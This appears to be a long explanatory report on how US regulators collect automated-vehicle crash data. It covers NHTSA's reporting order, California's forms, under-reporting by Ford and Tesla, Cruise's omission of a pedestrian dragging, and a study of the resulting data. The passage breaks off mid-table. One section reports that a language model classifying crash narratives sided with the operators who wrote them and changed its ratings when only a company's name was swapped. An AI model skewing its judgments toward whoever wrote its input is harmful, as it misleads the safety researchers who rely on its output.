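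The order also needs approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Federal agencies may collect information from the public only with the consent of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews regulations. Without a valid approval, the government cannot penalize anyone for not responding. OMB gave its last three-year approval on March 6, 2023. NHTSA opened docket NHTSA-2026-0529 on March 4, 2026, two days before that approval was due to expire, and received 14 comments, most of which favoured continuing. On May 26 it published its replies and asked for a three-year reinstatement, with another 30 days for comments. Jang's count includes crashes up to August, so companies kept reporting in the meantime. A new three-year approval would last into 2029, after the order itself expires.

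NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation (RIN 2127-AM63) so that it no longer expires. While the 2023 version was still in force, Mondaq reported that the agency would publish a proposal that November, but in May 2026 the agency was still planning one. NHTSA rejected most of the changes suggested in the 2026 comments because they would have altered the order's nature and scope, but said they might be raised in the future rulemaking. It has already said that it will look again at the 30-second window.

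A different rulemaking concerns how well an ADS must drive. The Office of Management and Budget's federal regulatory agenda scheduled an advance notice on "ADS Performance Assessment" for October 2026. In an advance notice, an agency asks for comments before it drafts a rule. NHTSA expects eventually to define the skills that an ADS must demonstrate in repeatable tests, and to choose metrics that "predict and track" safety outcomes for each skill. Tracking outcomes might require new data from companies, but the agenda entry includes no new crash report. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) described the administration's work on driving requirements as an attempt to address mishaps on the road. The agency's other proposals are about hardware. In October, Garner-Bunch's *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under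 NHTSA proposal* (2026) covered one that would allow special identification lights and remove manual controls that a driverless vehicle does not need.

NHTSA acknowledged in May that some states require additional or overlapping crash reports. Its policy is to replace what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state rules with consistent federal ones. For now, it encourages states to align their requirements with its own.

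### California's reports

California's collision form, OL316, has far fewer conditions for reporting. A company testing in the state must send it to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days of the crash. The company must state on the form whether the car was in autonomous or conventional mode, so crashes with a human driving are included. California has no $1,000 threshold, and companies must report a crash regardless of which vehicle struck the other. If the robotaxi that braked for the cyclist had belonged to a California test fleet, its operator would have had to report the crash even though it caused only $900 of damage.

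The DMV's testing rules also require an annual disengagement report. A disengagement happens when the automation fails, or when safety requires the test driver to take over immediately. Companies describe the circumstances of each one and state how many miles each vehicle drove in autonomous mode each month. The reports give the public mileage figures that the federal file lacks, but they cover only testing, so they exclude Waymo's commercial driverless miles, which make up most of its driving.

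Disengagements per mile are also a poor measure of safety. Companies decide for themselves whether a takeover was necessary, and those that test on difficult streets usually record more disengagements than those that stay on easy roads. The measure is least informative for the most important vehicles, those without a test driver, because nobody is on board to take over.

Mileage data for commercial robotaxi service come from the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses companies to carry passengers and collects quarterly data on trips and miles from operators. Researchers who want both crash and mileage data for one fleet may therefore have to combine federal and state records that use different definitions and cover different periods.

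California's newest rules also cover events other than crashes. Since July 2026, a law known as AB 1777 has allowed police officers to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to a manufacturer whose car breaks a traffic law while driving itself. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the DMV. The DMV's revised regulations, first proposed in April 2025, shift the focus from disengagements to system failures, hard braking and vehicles immobilized in traffic. These events are much more common than serious crashes and also occur in cars with no test driver.

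### What falls outside

The federal definition of a crash requires a physical impact, so companies do not have to report near misses. They also do not have to report a robotaxi braking so hard that a passenger falls and breaks a wrist, if the car hits no other road user or property. Some commenters asked NHTSA to collect data on near misses and successful automated interventions, but the agency declined because of the extra burden on companies.

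Most traffic violations are also missing from federal crash reports because they do not result in a collision. Examples include running a red light or passing a stopped school bus. California's new notices will capture some of these violations, but only when an officer sees one and decides to act. Federal crash reports also omit cases where a robotaxi stalls and blocks a fire engine without a collision.

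NHTSA can learn about such events from other sources, including owner complaints and news reports, and it can open an investigation without a crash. But this information does not go into the crash file, so researchers cannot use the file to count red-light violations or check whether near misses predict collisions.

Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many miles their vehicles drive. NHTSA calls its crash-reporting order an early-warning mechanism, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" scorecards, and says it can ask for mileage when it follows up on a crash.

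## Why do some reportable crashes go unreported or get reported late?

A crash appears in the public data only if every step of the reporting process works. The car has to detect the impact and record whether its automation was on, and the car or a person has to get that information to the manufacturer or operator. The company must then recognize that the crash meets NHTSA's criteria and file an accurate report, which NHTSA has to publish. Manufacturers often never hear about crashes involving privately owned Level 2 cars. Robotaxi operators usually learn of crashes immediately, so the public record of those crashes depends mostly on how much the operators disclose.

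### Two fatal crashes that Ford heard about late

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) gives the best account of the early failures. It covers two crashes of Ford Mustang Mach-Es that were using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system.

On the night of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mach-E traveling at about 75 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio hit a Honda that had stopped in the center lane, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E traveling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia hit a stationary Hyundai and pushed it into a stationary Toyota. The drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota, one standing on the road and the other climbing out of the car, both died. Neither the Mach-E nor its driver braked or steered away in either crash.

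The NTSB blamed both crashes mainly on drivers who relied too heavily on the automation. The San Antonio driver was probably looking at the navigation screen. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol, and perhaps also by cannabis, and was probably using a phone. The board also found that Ford's technology contributed. In San Antonio, the car's systems could not detect and respond to the stationary Honda, and in Philadelphia, BlueCruise let the driver go far above the speed limit.

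Ford learned of the San Antonio crash on March 8, 13 days after it happened, because the driver had posted about it on a forum that Ford staff monitor. The company got the police report and filed with NHTSA the next day. Without that post, the crash might never have been reported. Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash on April 4, a month after it happened, when NTSB investigators contacted the company for details. Ford does not seem to have broken the reporting rules in either case, since the deadline runs from the day a company receives notice of a crash.

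Ford was collecting data from both cars through two programmes it had set up to evaluate BlueCruise, but neither transmitted whether an air bag had deployed. One recorded speed, location and BlueCruise status every second on approved highways and sent the data in periodically. Its record of the San Antonio trip stops five and a half minutes before the crash, and it captured nothing of the Philadelphia trip. The other programme, which covered a random selection of cars, logged whether drivers were watching the road. Its last entries came six seconds before the San Antonio crash and 23 seconds before the Philadelphia crash.

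The cars also had 911 Assist, which calls emergency services after a crash. It is off by default, and the driver has to switch it on and pair a phone. It made no call in San Antonio. In Philadelphia it called and also sent crash data to Ford, but the data did not show whether BlueCruise was on. Ford therefore seems to have had one set of data showing the crash and another showing the car in hands-free mode 23 seconds earlier, within the order's 30-second window, but nobody had designed a system to combine them.

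Both Ford drivers told police at the scene that the automation had been on, but their statements did not alert Ford. The police could not easily have checked the statements, because federal rules do not require event data recorders, the "black boxes" in cars, to record the use of driver assistance. The NTSB found that without Ford's help, neither it nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was active. Even with that help, the San Antonio car's main BlueCruise module had no record of the crash. Ford suggested that the module had lost power, although police footage showed the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash.

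### One carmaker files 85% of the reports

Ford submitted 35 Level 2 reports from July 2021 to December 2025, and the NTSB looked at how the company had learned of each crash.

| How Ford learned of the crash | Reports |
|---|---|
| The driver or the driver's representative | 16 |
| A complaint that the owner had filed with NHTSA | 2 |
| Telematics (data the car sends wirelessly) | 2 |
| NTSB inquiry | 1 |
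| Ford's search of social media | 1 |
| Another developer of automated driving | 1 |
| Ford's own test operation | 1 |
| Unknown | 11 |

Of the two telematics entries, one concerned a pickup on which Ford was testing an unreleased system, and the description of the other shows that the driver had told Ford about the crash. So none of the reports with a known source clearly began with a customer's car alerting the company.

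Over the same period, nine other manufacturers reported fewer than ten incidents each, eight reported between 10 and 31, one reported 60, and one reported 99. Tesla reported 2,439, about 85% of the total, and 83% of its reports listed telematics as the source. These figures imply that the manufacturers other than Tesla together filed about 430 reports, and only about a quarter of those listed telematics.

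The NTSB accepted that some systems may crash more often than others, but thought the gap in reported crashes was too large for that to be the main cause. Level 2 technology is common outside Tesla. Among 2023 models from nine other major carmakers, 54% of vehicles had the lane centering and speed control that make up a Level 2 system. The board concluded that the federal database "likely does not reflect the full extent of L2-related crashes".

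This conclusion is sound, but telematics probably doesn't explain the whole gap. About 415 Tesla reports didn't list telematics, still more than four times any other carmaker's total. Tesla owners may use the system for more of their driving or on harder roads, or they may crash more often when using it. The file contains no mileage, so it can't be used to separate these explanations.

The NTSB did not estimate how many crashes are missing, but a crude calculation suggests the number could be large. Of Tesla's reports, 17% did not list telematics. If owners' complaints, lawsuits and other sources besides telematics picked up that same share of every carmaker's crashes, the other carmakers' roughly 320 reports from such sources would represent about 1,900 crashes, more than four times the number they reported. The true figure is probably lower, because Tesla would have learned of many of its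 crashes even without telematics.

NHTSA warned of this problem in June 2022, less than a year after the first reports came in. It noted that even an owner who contacted the manufacturer might not mention that the automation was on, and that data from a car with limited recording could not show whether it was. The NTSB now wants NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturers of reportable crashes automatically.

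### Tesla's late reports

Automatic notification can fail too. On August 19, 2025, NHTSA opened an audit (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025) of Tesla, the manufacturer with by far the most telematics reports. Tesla had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes, some in a single batch. At the time, companies generally had to report within one or five days of receiving notice of a crash. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection and told the agency that it had fixed the problem, according to Claims Journal (2025).

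In September 2025, NHTSA listed 123 suspect reports in a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). That is equivalent to about 5% of the Level 2 incidents Tesla had reported by the end of 2025. The agency's questions suggest it suspected outages in the software that searches Tesla's databases, and components in the cars that failed to communicate even though the crash had not damaged them. Tesla had also realized that some of its data sources were not identifying crashes as intended, and had begun reviewing older data. It had given the source of some late reports as "Internal Data Process Review" or "Employee Verbal Notification".

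A long delay between a crash and its report is not necessarily a violation. If a faulty component sent no data, Tesla had no notice until it learned of the crash in some other way. The case is harder if the data reached Tesla's servers but nobody read it. The order defines notice to include information received in electronic form, so Tesla arguably had notice before any employee looked at the data. NHTSA asked for the date of first notice for each of the listed reports, and much of the legal outcome probably depends on those dates.

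The audit also covered how a company decides that a crash is reportable. NHTSA had received allegations that customers had told Tesla about crashes with the automation engaged and that Tesla might not have reported them. In September, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter asking for a list of every such case. When it reissued the letter on October 10, it replaced that request with a question about how Tesla treats complaints and lawsuits that its own data do not corroborate. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people. According to a headline the agency cited, Tesla had attributed that crash to a drunk driver.

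The order doesn't let companies wait for verification, because a company that reported only the crashes its telematics confirmed would leave out those in which the telematics had failed.

Tesla sent NHTSA an initial response on November 21, 2025. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked the agency to keep the marked parts of the response secret permanently, arguing that they would show competitors how its cars transmit data and how it investigates incidents. NHTSA does not appear to have published a finding or imposed a penalty since then, so the public has only Tesla's brief explanation of why the reports were late.

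Tesla's reports may be incomplete as well as late. In March 2026 NHTSA closed a preliminary evaluation of crashes in poor visibility involving Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system. In its closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency noted that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led the company to under-report such crashes. Tesla's count of 2,439 may therefore be too low, even though it is already far higher than any other company's.

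### What Cruise left out

A robotaxi operator owns its cars, monitors them remotely and keeps their logs, so it will rarely miss a serious collision, though it might overlook a light scrape on an empty car until the car returns to the depot. Cruise knew within hours what had happened in its worst crash and still did not report it properly.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

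Cruise filed its first report with NHTSA on time, but neither that report nor the update ten days after the crash said that the car had dragged a pedestrian. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct, found in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators on October 3. Staff had planned to show officials the full video instead of describing the dragging. A poor internet connection disrupted some of the showings, and nobody mentioned the dragging.

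California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. It accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology and said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise later paid $112,500 to settle with the California Public Utilities Commission. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty for its incomplete reports. That November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. The penalties came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a General Motors subsidiary. The suspension hurt Cruise far more, since the company took its driverless cars off the road nationwide within days.

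The federal file had a row for this crash from the start, so a simple count of crashes would have included it. But the file lacked the information investigators most needed, which was that the software could make a car pull over with a person under it. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 to correct that behaviour.

One case is little evidence of how often operators omit information from crash reports. Cruise's omission was discovered because the crash was severe, cameras had filmed it, and several agencies were asking questions at once. A similar omission from the report of a minor collision would be much less likely to be discovered. But every operator has since seen how the episode hurt Cruise, which probably deters concealment more than the fines do.

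### Will privately owned driverless cars bring the Level 2 problem with them?

Nearly all ADS vehicles now belong to fleets, but manufacturers hope to sell them to households. Mercedes-Benz has already offered a Level 3 system to private buyers in California and Nevada, yet the only Level 3 cars in Espeland's count were prototypes. Either customers' cars had no reportable crashes in those years, or they had crashes that the manufacturer did not hear about. The data would look the same in both cases.

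The maker of a privately owned ADS car would have stronger reasons than Ford had to find out about crashes, because its system is doing the driving and it can expect to be sued. It could also build the car to send an alert with the state of the automation whenever an air bag opens. Manufacturers that do this should learn of most serious crashes quickly, but no federal rule requires it. California law requires autonomous vehicles to store sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision, which helps an investigator who already knows about the crash but does not notify anyone. Owners might also refuse to share data, as Ford's customers can without losing BlueCruise.

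Minor crashes would be harder to catch. Companies must report even a scrape if the ADS vehicle hit a parked car, but such a collision doesn't open an air bag, and the sensors may not register it as a crash. A fleet operator can inspect its cars every night, whereas a private owner has little reason to tell the manufacturer about a scratched bumper. Because so many minor ADS crashes are reportable, privately owned ADS vehicles could produce even more missing reports than Level 2 cars do now. Reported crashes per vehicle might then fall as households bought more ADS vehicles, even if the vehicles drove no better.

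### Counting the missing crashes

Nobody knows how many ADS crashes are missing from the federal file, because it contains only submitted reports. NHTSA's audit of Tesla had the same limitation. The agency started with reports that Tesla had eventually submitted, so it could identify late reports far more easily than missing ones.

Finding unreported crashes requires records compiled by someone other than the company. Police reports are the obvious choice for robotaxis, since an officer can see that nobody is driving and the registration shows who owns the car. They are much less useful for Level 2 cars, as the Ford crashes showed. Insurance claims would add many collisions that the police never attended, because drivers have good reason to claim when a robotaxi damages their car. Ambulance and hospital records could reveal injuries that the operator did not know about, and deaths can be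 checked against FARS, the federal census of fatal crashes. California's collision reports can show whether a company told the state and federal governments the same thing, but the company writes both reports, so they can't reveal a crash that it missed or concealed.

With two independent lists, researchers can estimate the total by a method called capture–recapture, which ecologists use to count animals. If one list has *a* crashes, the other has *b*, and *m* crashes appear on both, the estimated total is

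N ≈ ab / m

Suppose that in one city a robotaxi company has reported 100 crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, the police have recorded 80, and 76 are on both lists. The company has then reported 76 of the 80 crashes known to the police, or 95%. If it also reported 95% of the crashes the police did not record, the true total is about 105. The company has missed about five, four of which the police recorded.

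The method assumes that crashes on one list are no more likely than other crashes to be on the second. But severe crashes are more likely to be on both, which makes the estimate too low. The assumption is more reasonable for a robotaxi company that detects crashes with its own sensors than for a carmaker that relies on customers' claims, since people who file claims have often also called the police. Researchers can reduce the problem by making a separate estimate for each level of severity, but there are so few serious robotaxi crashes that some levels would have almost no data.

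Matching the lists is also difficult because NHTSA's public file gives only the month and year of each crash and omits the last six characters of the vehicle identification number. Two Waymo collisions on busy streets in the same city and month may be hard to tell apart. NHTSA has the full details and could do the matching itself. If it checked 100 police-recorded robotaxi crashes that fell within the order's scope and found all of them in the company reports, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 3% on the share of such police-recorded crashes missing from those reports.

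## How reliable are the reports that are filed?

Crash reports filed with the federal government can still mislead researchers. Companies answer the same question on the form differently, tow their cars for reasons other than damage, and write narratives that omit facts they entered elsewhere on the form. They can also withhold the narrative altogether. Jang quantified several of these problems while preparing the ADS reports to compare them with CRSS, the national sample of police-reported crashes.

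### From 3,773 filings to 2,450 crashes

NHTSA keeps reports filed before June 16, 2025 in an archive and publishes later ones separately, with somewhat different fields. Jang combined the two sets and cut them down in stages.

| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| All ADS filings | | 3,773 |
| Keep only the latest version of each report | 437 | 3,336 |
| Drop reports that do not confirm the ADS was engaged | 83 | 3,253 |
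| Drop crashes in parking lots | 222 | 3,031 |
| Merge separate reports of the same crash | 363 | 2,668 |
| Drop events whose narrative puts them out of scope | 218 | 2,450 |

The check on engagement is necessary because companies sometimes labelled a Level 2 system as an ADS, or the reverse, under earlier versions of the order, as NHTSA acknowledges. Parking-lot crashes are real, but keeping them would make the comparison unfair because the human data cover only public roads.

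Duplicate reports are less of a problem than commonly thought. NHTSA gives reports of the same crash a shared incident number. Jang found that this number links reports from different companies, although researchers often assume it links only reports from the same company. It already linked 149 groups of reports from Cruise and General Motors, and 139 from Waymo and the transport company Transdev. Only five pairs of reports on the same crash lacked a shared incident number, and their narratives included each other's report numbers.

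Researchers who merge duplicate reports must still decide which version to believe. In its April letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) complained that duplicate records often contain different information. It also asked the agency to keep the identifying numbers consistent between releases and never leave them blank. NHTSA warns that these numbers may be missing or wrong if a company has mistyped a field such as the vehicle identification number. Researchers therefore can't assume that a program written for last month's file will work correctly on the newest one.

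The last step depends on the narratives. Jang removed 218 events: 174 because the ADS was not engaged at impact, 38 because they were not crashes (a suspected collision might turn out to be a pothole), and 11 because they happened on private property. These counts add up to more than 218 because five events failed more than one test. Jang kept events whose narratives were unclear.

The companies may have been right to report the 174, since the order's 30-second window includes crashes in which a test driver had just taken over. A study of how automated cars crash while driving themselves can reasonably exclude such a crash. But the driver may have taken over because the car was about to hit something, so an investigator looking for defects would want to include the crash.

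### Driverless cars, tow trucks and empty seats

Filtering the 2,450 crashes for those with "None" in the driver or operator field misses some driverless crashes, because companies fill in that field differently. Waymo enters "None" for a car with nobody at the wheel, whereas Cruise always entered a remote operator. Among the 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024, the years for which CRSS data exist, filtering for "None" gives 456 driverless crashes, 455 of them Waymo's. Including remote operators raises the total to 576, of which 121 belong to other companies. The crashes missed by the "None" filter include the 2023 one in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

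The wider filter can count a crash as driverless when a human was driving the car remotely. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* describes two such crashes in Austin. In July 2025, the safety monitor on board asked for help because the car would not move forward. A remote operator took control and drove it over a curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another remote operator drove a car into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Jang ran every comparison with both definitions of driverless, which is probably the best anyone can do with the current form.

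Tow-aways are probably not a reliable measure of severity. A tow truck took away only the ADS vehicle in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which it took the other party's. Damage is unlikely to explain the difference, because the ADS vehicle is so often stationary when someone else hits it. Fleets also tow cars that can't resume driving themselves, for instance because a minor impact has misaligned a sensor.

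The number of crashes counted as serious depends heavily on which tows are included. Jang counted a crash as serious if it involved a visible injury or worse, an air-bag deployment or a tow. Under this rule, 1,052 of the 2,450 crashes qualified, but only 384 did when tows of the fleet's own car were excluded. Nearly two thirds of the apparently serious crashes had therefore qualified solely because a fleet had its own car towed.

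Some apparent findings also disappeared under the strict rule. Under the loose rule, reversing crashes made up 10.3 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones, and same-direction sideswipes 2.2 times as large a share. Under the strict rule, no reversing crashes remained, and the ratio for sideswipes fell to 0.34. However, the strict rule does not count ADS vehicles that really were too badly damaged to drive.

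Empty cars distort comparisons of injuries between driverless and human-driven vehicles. The form has no field for the number of people aboard, but its question about passengers' seat belts includes an answer for vehicles with no passenger. By that measure, 52.1% of the 167 driverless crashes that Jang compared with human-driven ones involved an empty vehicle. At least one person was injured in 28.1% of the driverless crashes and 65.6% of the human-driven ones, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. In the 80 driverless crashes with a passenger aboard, the share was 43.8%, which narrows the gap to 21.8 points. Empty cars thus account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity.

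The 42% figure is rough. With only 80 crashes, the share for occupied cars could be off by about 11 percentage points in either direction. Trips with passengers may also differ from empty repositioning trips in route, time of day and speed. If some of the 167 crashes were included only because a fleet towed its own car, they would lower the driverless injury share for a reason unrelated to occupancy.

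### What the narratives leave out

The narrative is the part of a crash report that people read, but it is often less complete than the form's fixed fields. Jang discovered how incomplete narratives were while using a language model to judge from each one whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. The model was instructed to answer "yes" if certain facts were present, including an injury, an air-bag deployment or police attendance. Jang then looked for crashes that the model had marked "no" even though the fixed fields recorded one of those facts. In each case, either the model had made a mistake or the narrative had left the fact out.

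| Fact recorded in the fixed fields | Crashes | Marked "no" because the narrative omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | 241 | 18 (7.5%) |
| Air-bag deployment | 112 | 20 (17.9%) |
| Police agency named | 512 | 237 (46.3%) |

In only five cases, the model overlooked a fact that was in the text. The true rate of omission must be at least as high as the table suggests, and is probably higher, because if a narrative left out an injury but mentioned that an air bag had opened, the model would have answered "yes" and the missing injury would have gone unnoticed.

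A company that omits a fact from the narrative but reports it in the fixed fields has not hidden it. However, researchers or journalists who judge a crash's severity from the narrative alone will mistake some serious crashes for trivial ones. They can avoid much of this error by checking the fixed fields first.

The two parts of a report rarely contradict each other. Jang could compare them on injury severity for only 623 of 2,653 crashes, presumably because many narratives did not mention injuries, but they matched in 97.9% of those cases.

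Some reports are also vaguely worded. IIHS found that "minor damage" sometimes obviously meant a scratched bumper and at other times seemed to mean something more like a broken rear windshield. The order's $1,000 threshold makes this distinction more important than it used to be, but readers often can't tell which was meant.

### A language model takes the operator's side

Unlike CRSS, the company reports don't sort crashes into standard types, such as rear-end collisions and left turns across oncoming traffic, so researchers have to work out the type from the narrative. IIHS staff did this by hand for their own study, but the institute now calls narratives "increasingly unsustainable" as a way of studying the whole file. Jang instead used a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and gave it one narrative at a time along with the name of the reporting company.

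The model also classified whether the ADS vehicle struck the other vehicle or was struck by it. It was instructed to use the geometry of the contact and ignore fault. Jang checked its answers against the fixed fields that record which part of each vehicle made contact. According to those fields, the ADS vehicle was the striking one in 26 crashes. The model identified seven of them, a recall of 27%. The apparent share of crashes in which the ADS vehicle did the striking was 10.7% based on the fields, but 4.1% based on the model's answers.

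In a wider check on 1,604 crashes, the model's overall accuracy on the same question was 86.7%. But when most ADS vehicles were hit by something else, a model can score well overall and still miss most of the cases that would interest a safety investigator.

Jang attributes the misses to the model drifting towards the framing of the operators, who wrote the narratives. If a narrative says that another driver cut in front of a robotaxi, a reader may see the robotaxi as the victim, even if its front bumper made the contact. The explanation is plausible, but the instructions may also have contributed. They defined an ADS vehicle as "struck" if another vehicle hit it while it was stationary or "lawfully-proceeding", and whether a car is proceeding lawfully is a question about fault. Some of the 19 misses might be defensible under that definition.

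Another test supports Jang's concern about framing. Jang edited 50 narratives, sometimes adding a fact that should make the crash reportable to the police and sometimes changing a detail that should make no difference. Adding a relevant fact, such as an injury or an air-bag deployment, raised the model's rating in 94% to 100% of cases. But irrelevant edits also changed the rating about 18% of the time, and replacing only the operator's name changed it in 14% of cases. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs of the model. Even so, a method that can rate the same crash differently under another company's name is an unreliable way to compare companies.

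### Which differences survive

Jang accepted a difference between ADS and human crashes only if it held under every definition of a reportable crash, both definitions of driverless, and all three ways of treating tows (counting any tow, only the other party's, or none). The difference also had to hold after Jang reweighted the human crashes to reflect the conditions in which ADS vehicles drive. Two differences in crash type met all these requirements.

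Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. With remote operators included, the driverless share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, depending on the specification. For single-vehicle crashes, it was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. Waymo's own crash rates are consistent with these results, showing especially large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle injury crashes.

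The language model's crash types matched the fixed fields in only 74.4% of the cases that Jang could check, so its errors could in principle have produced these results. This is not a concern for single-vehicle crashes, because the model identified all 59 that the fields did and erred only by putting too many other crashes in the category. Correcting those errors makes the driverless share even smaller.

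The turning result is less certain because the fixed fields can't identify these crashes directly. Jang instead counted every crash with another motor vehicle in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn, which is bound to overstate the driverless total. Even so, the driverless share was only 0.57 to 0.76 times the human share. Against the reweighted human data, however, the same count gave a driverless share 1.24 times the human share. Unlike the single-vehicle result, the turning result therefore relies partly on the model's reading of the narratives.

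For rear-end crashes, Jang used the contact fields, rather than the model's judgment, to determine who struck whom. In the more serious of these crashes, driverless vehicles hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times they were hit from behind (a ratio of 0.121, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers the ratio is 1, since a rear-end crash between two of them has one striking vehicle and one struck.

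Quasi-induced exposure, as the method is known, uses how often vehicles are hit as a rough measure of how much they are on the road. If driverless cars get hit more often than other cars because they brake abruptly, the ratio makes them look better than they are. Jang saw no sign of this, because driverless cars were stationary at impact in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven vehicles. That check would miss cars that braked hard but were still moving when hit from behind.

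These comparisons do not address crash rates and cover only 2021 to 2024. Waymo accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes even under the wider definition. Without Waymo, the rear-end ratio is similar, at 0.143, but its interval runs from zero to 0.45. The fixed fields Jang used to check the model are also limited because the same companies filled them in.

### Who withholds the narrative

Companies can ask NHTSA to treat three fields as confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative. If a company files the request properly, NHTSA withholds the information until its chief counsel decides whether the claim is justified. The agency's investigators can still read everything, so redaction mainly affects outsiders. IIHS questioned the removal of road names, which other crash databases publish.

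Tesla was the only ADS operator that withheld every narrative. It stopped in May 2026, when updated versions of its 17 ADS reports appeared without the confidentiality claim. In six of the reported crashes, another road user hit a stationary Tesla. In eight, the Tesla hit something stationary, such as a chain, a pole or a parked tow truck. These eight include the two crashes in which a remote operator was driving. For one of the two, the fixed fields show a Tesla with its ADS engaged hitting a fence at 8 mph and causing a minor injury, so a reader without the narrative would probably have blamed the software.

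Tesla's ADS narratives have stayed public since then, which allowed Electrek (2026) to describe four more crashes in July. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a September report about a car that drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph with two riders aboard, one of whom alleged that they had sought medical care.

Nothing similar has happened with Level 2 reports. In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Lambert (2026) found that Tesla still withholds about 99.9% of its Level 2 narratives, along with the software version and the operational design domain field. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of theirs. Since Tesla files about 85% of all Level 2 reports, the public can read the narrative for only about 15% of them. A study that relied on narratives, as Jang's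 does for ADS crashes, would leave out nearly all of Tesla's Level 2 crashes.

Tesla has defended withholding crash data on commercial grounds. Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public* reports that when the *Washington Post* sued NHTSA for the data, Tesla argued that rivals could use them to judge how well each version of its software worked. In a March 2026 letter about follow-up data on eight reported incidents, Tesla made much the same argument as it did in NHTSA's audit of its late reports. It also said that disclosure would reveal details of its software and its capabilities.

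A federal judge in Washington largely accepted the commercial argument on March 25, 2026. According to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), the judge ruled that NHTSA may withhold Tesla's version data and narratives under the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential business information. The judge also found that the agency had not justified withholding other manufacturers' information, or Tesla's entries on whether its cars were inside their operational design domain.

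Other carmakers publish their narratives, but that did not help the *Post*, because the legal test is how the particular company customarily treats the information. It helped Tesla that NHTSA had "routinely" granted its requests, and the judge found that Tesla had reasonably come to rely on that. Tesla disclosed its ADS narratives just weeks after a court had upheld its right to keep narratives secret in a case about driver assistance. The disclosure seems to have been voluntary, and Tesla could presumably try to withhold future ADS narratives.

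The commercial argument for confidentiality has some merit, since a rival with the narrative and software version for thousands of crashes could learn something about which releases had which faults. But Waymo discloses both the narratives and the software versions for its robotaxis and has kept expanding. Consumer Reports (2026) accepts that some technical information may deserve protection, but argues that the details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever" be confidential.

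*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes in which Teslas with driver assistance engaged were stationary in live traffic lanes. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars had stopped. Lambert has been trying to fill such gaps by matching the fields that remain public, including the city, month, vehicle, speed and time of day, with local news stories. This can recover some facts about fatal crashes that made the news, but it is of little use for the many lesser crashes that no newspaper covered.

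## What do NTSB and NHTSA investigations add to the crash reports?

NTSB and NHTSA investigators can get the video, software logs and company records that a crash report leaves out, so they can often establish why a vehicle drove as it did. But the agencies investigate very few crashes and don't choose them at random, so their files are a poor source for estimating how often driving software fails.

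### How the two agencies work

The NTSB must investigate civil aviation accidents, but it can choose which road crashes it investigates. It makes the companies and public bodies involved "parties" to the investigation, and they supply much of the evidence. The board looks for a probable cause and does not assign blame. Nobody may use its report as evidence in a civil suit for damages over the accident, which probably makes companies more willing to cooperate. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman expected a preliminary report on one of this year's Waymo cases within 30 days and a final report after 12 to 24 months.

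NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation can look into a possible defect in vehicles or equipment after a crash report, an owner's complaint, a news story or a petition from the public. The first formal stage is usually a preliminary evaluation, which the office announces in a "resume" of a page or two. It may then begin a longer engineering analysis, but companies often recall their vehicles before that. If NHTSA doubts that a recall fixed the problem, it can open a recall query.

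NHTSA gets most of its evidence by sending the company compulsory questions. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about cars that passed stopped school buses, it asked for video starting at least 30 seconds before each incident, synchronized with the car's planned path and its predictions of where other road users would go. It also asked for recordings of any remote assistance, an explanation of each decision by the software, and a list of relevant design changes since March 2020. A company that fails to answer risks the same penalties as one that fails to report a crash.

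NHTSA also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. This count is a better measure of exposure than mileage for this problem, because dividing illegal passes by encounters gives the failure rate. Waymo's recall report, filed a week later, does not include the count.

| | NTSB | NHTSA defect investigations | Crash file |
|---|---|---|---|
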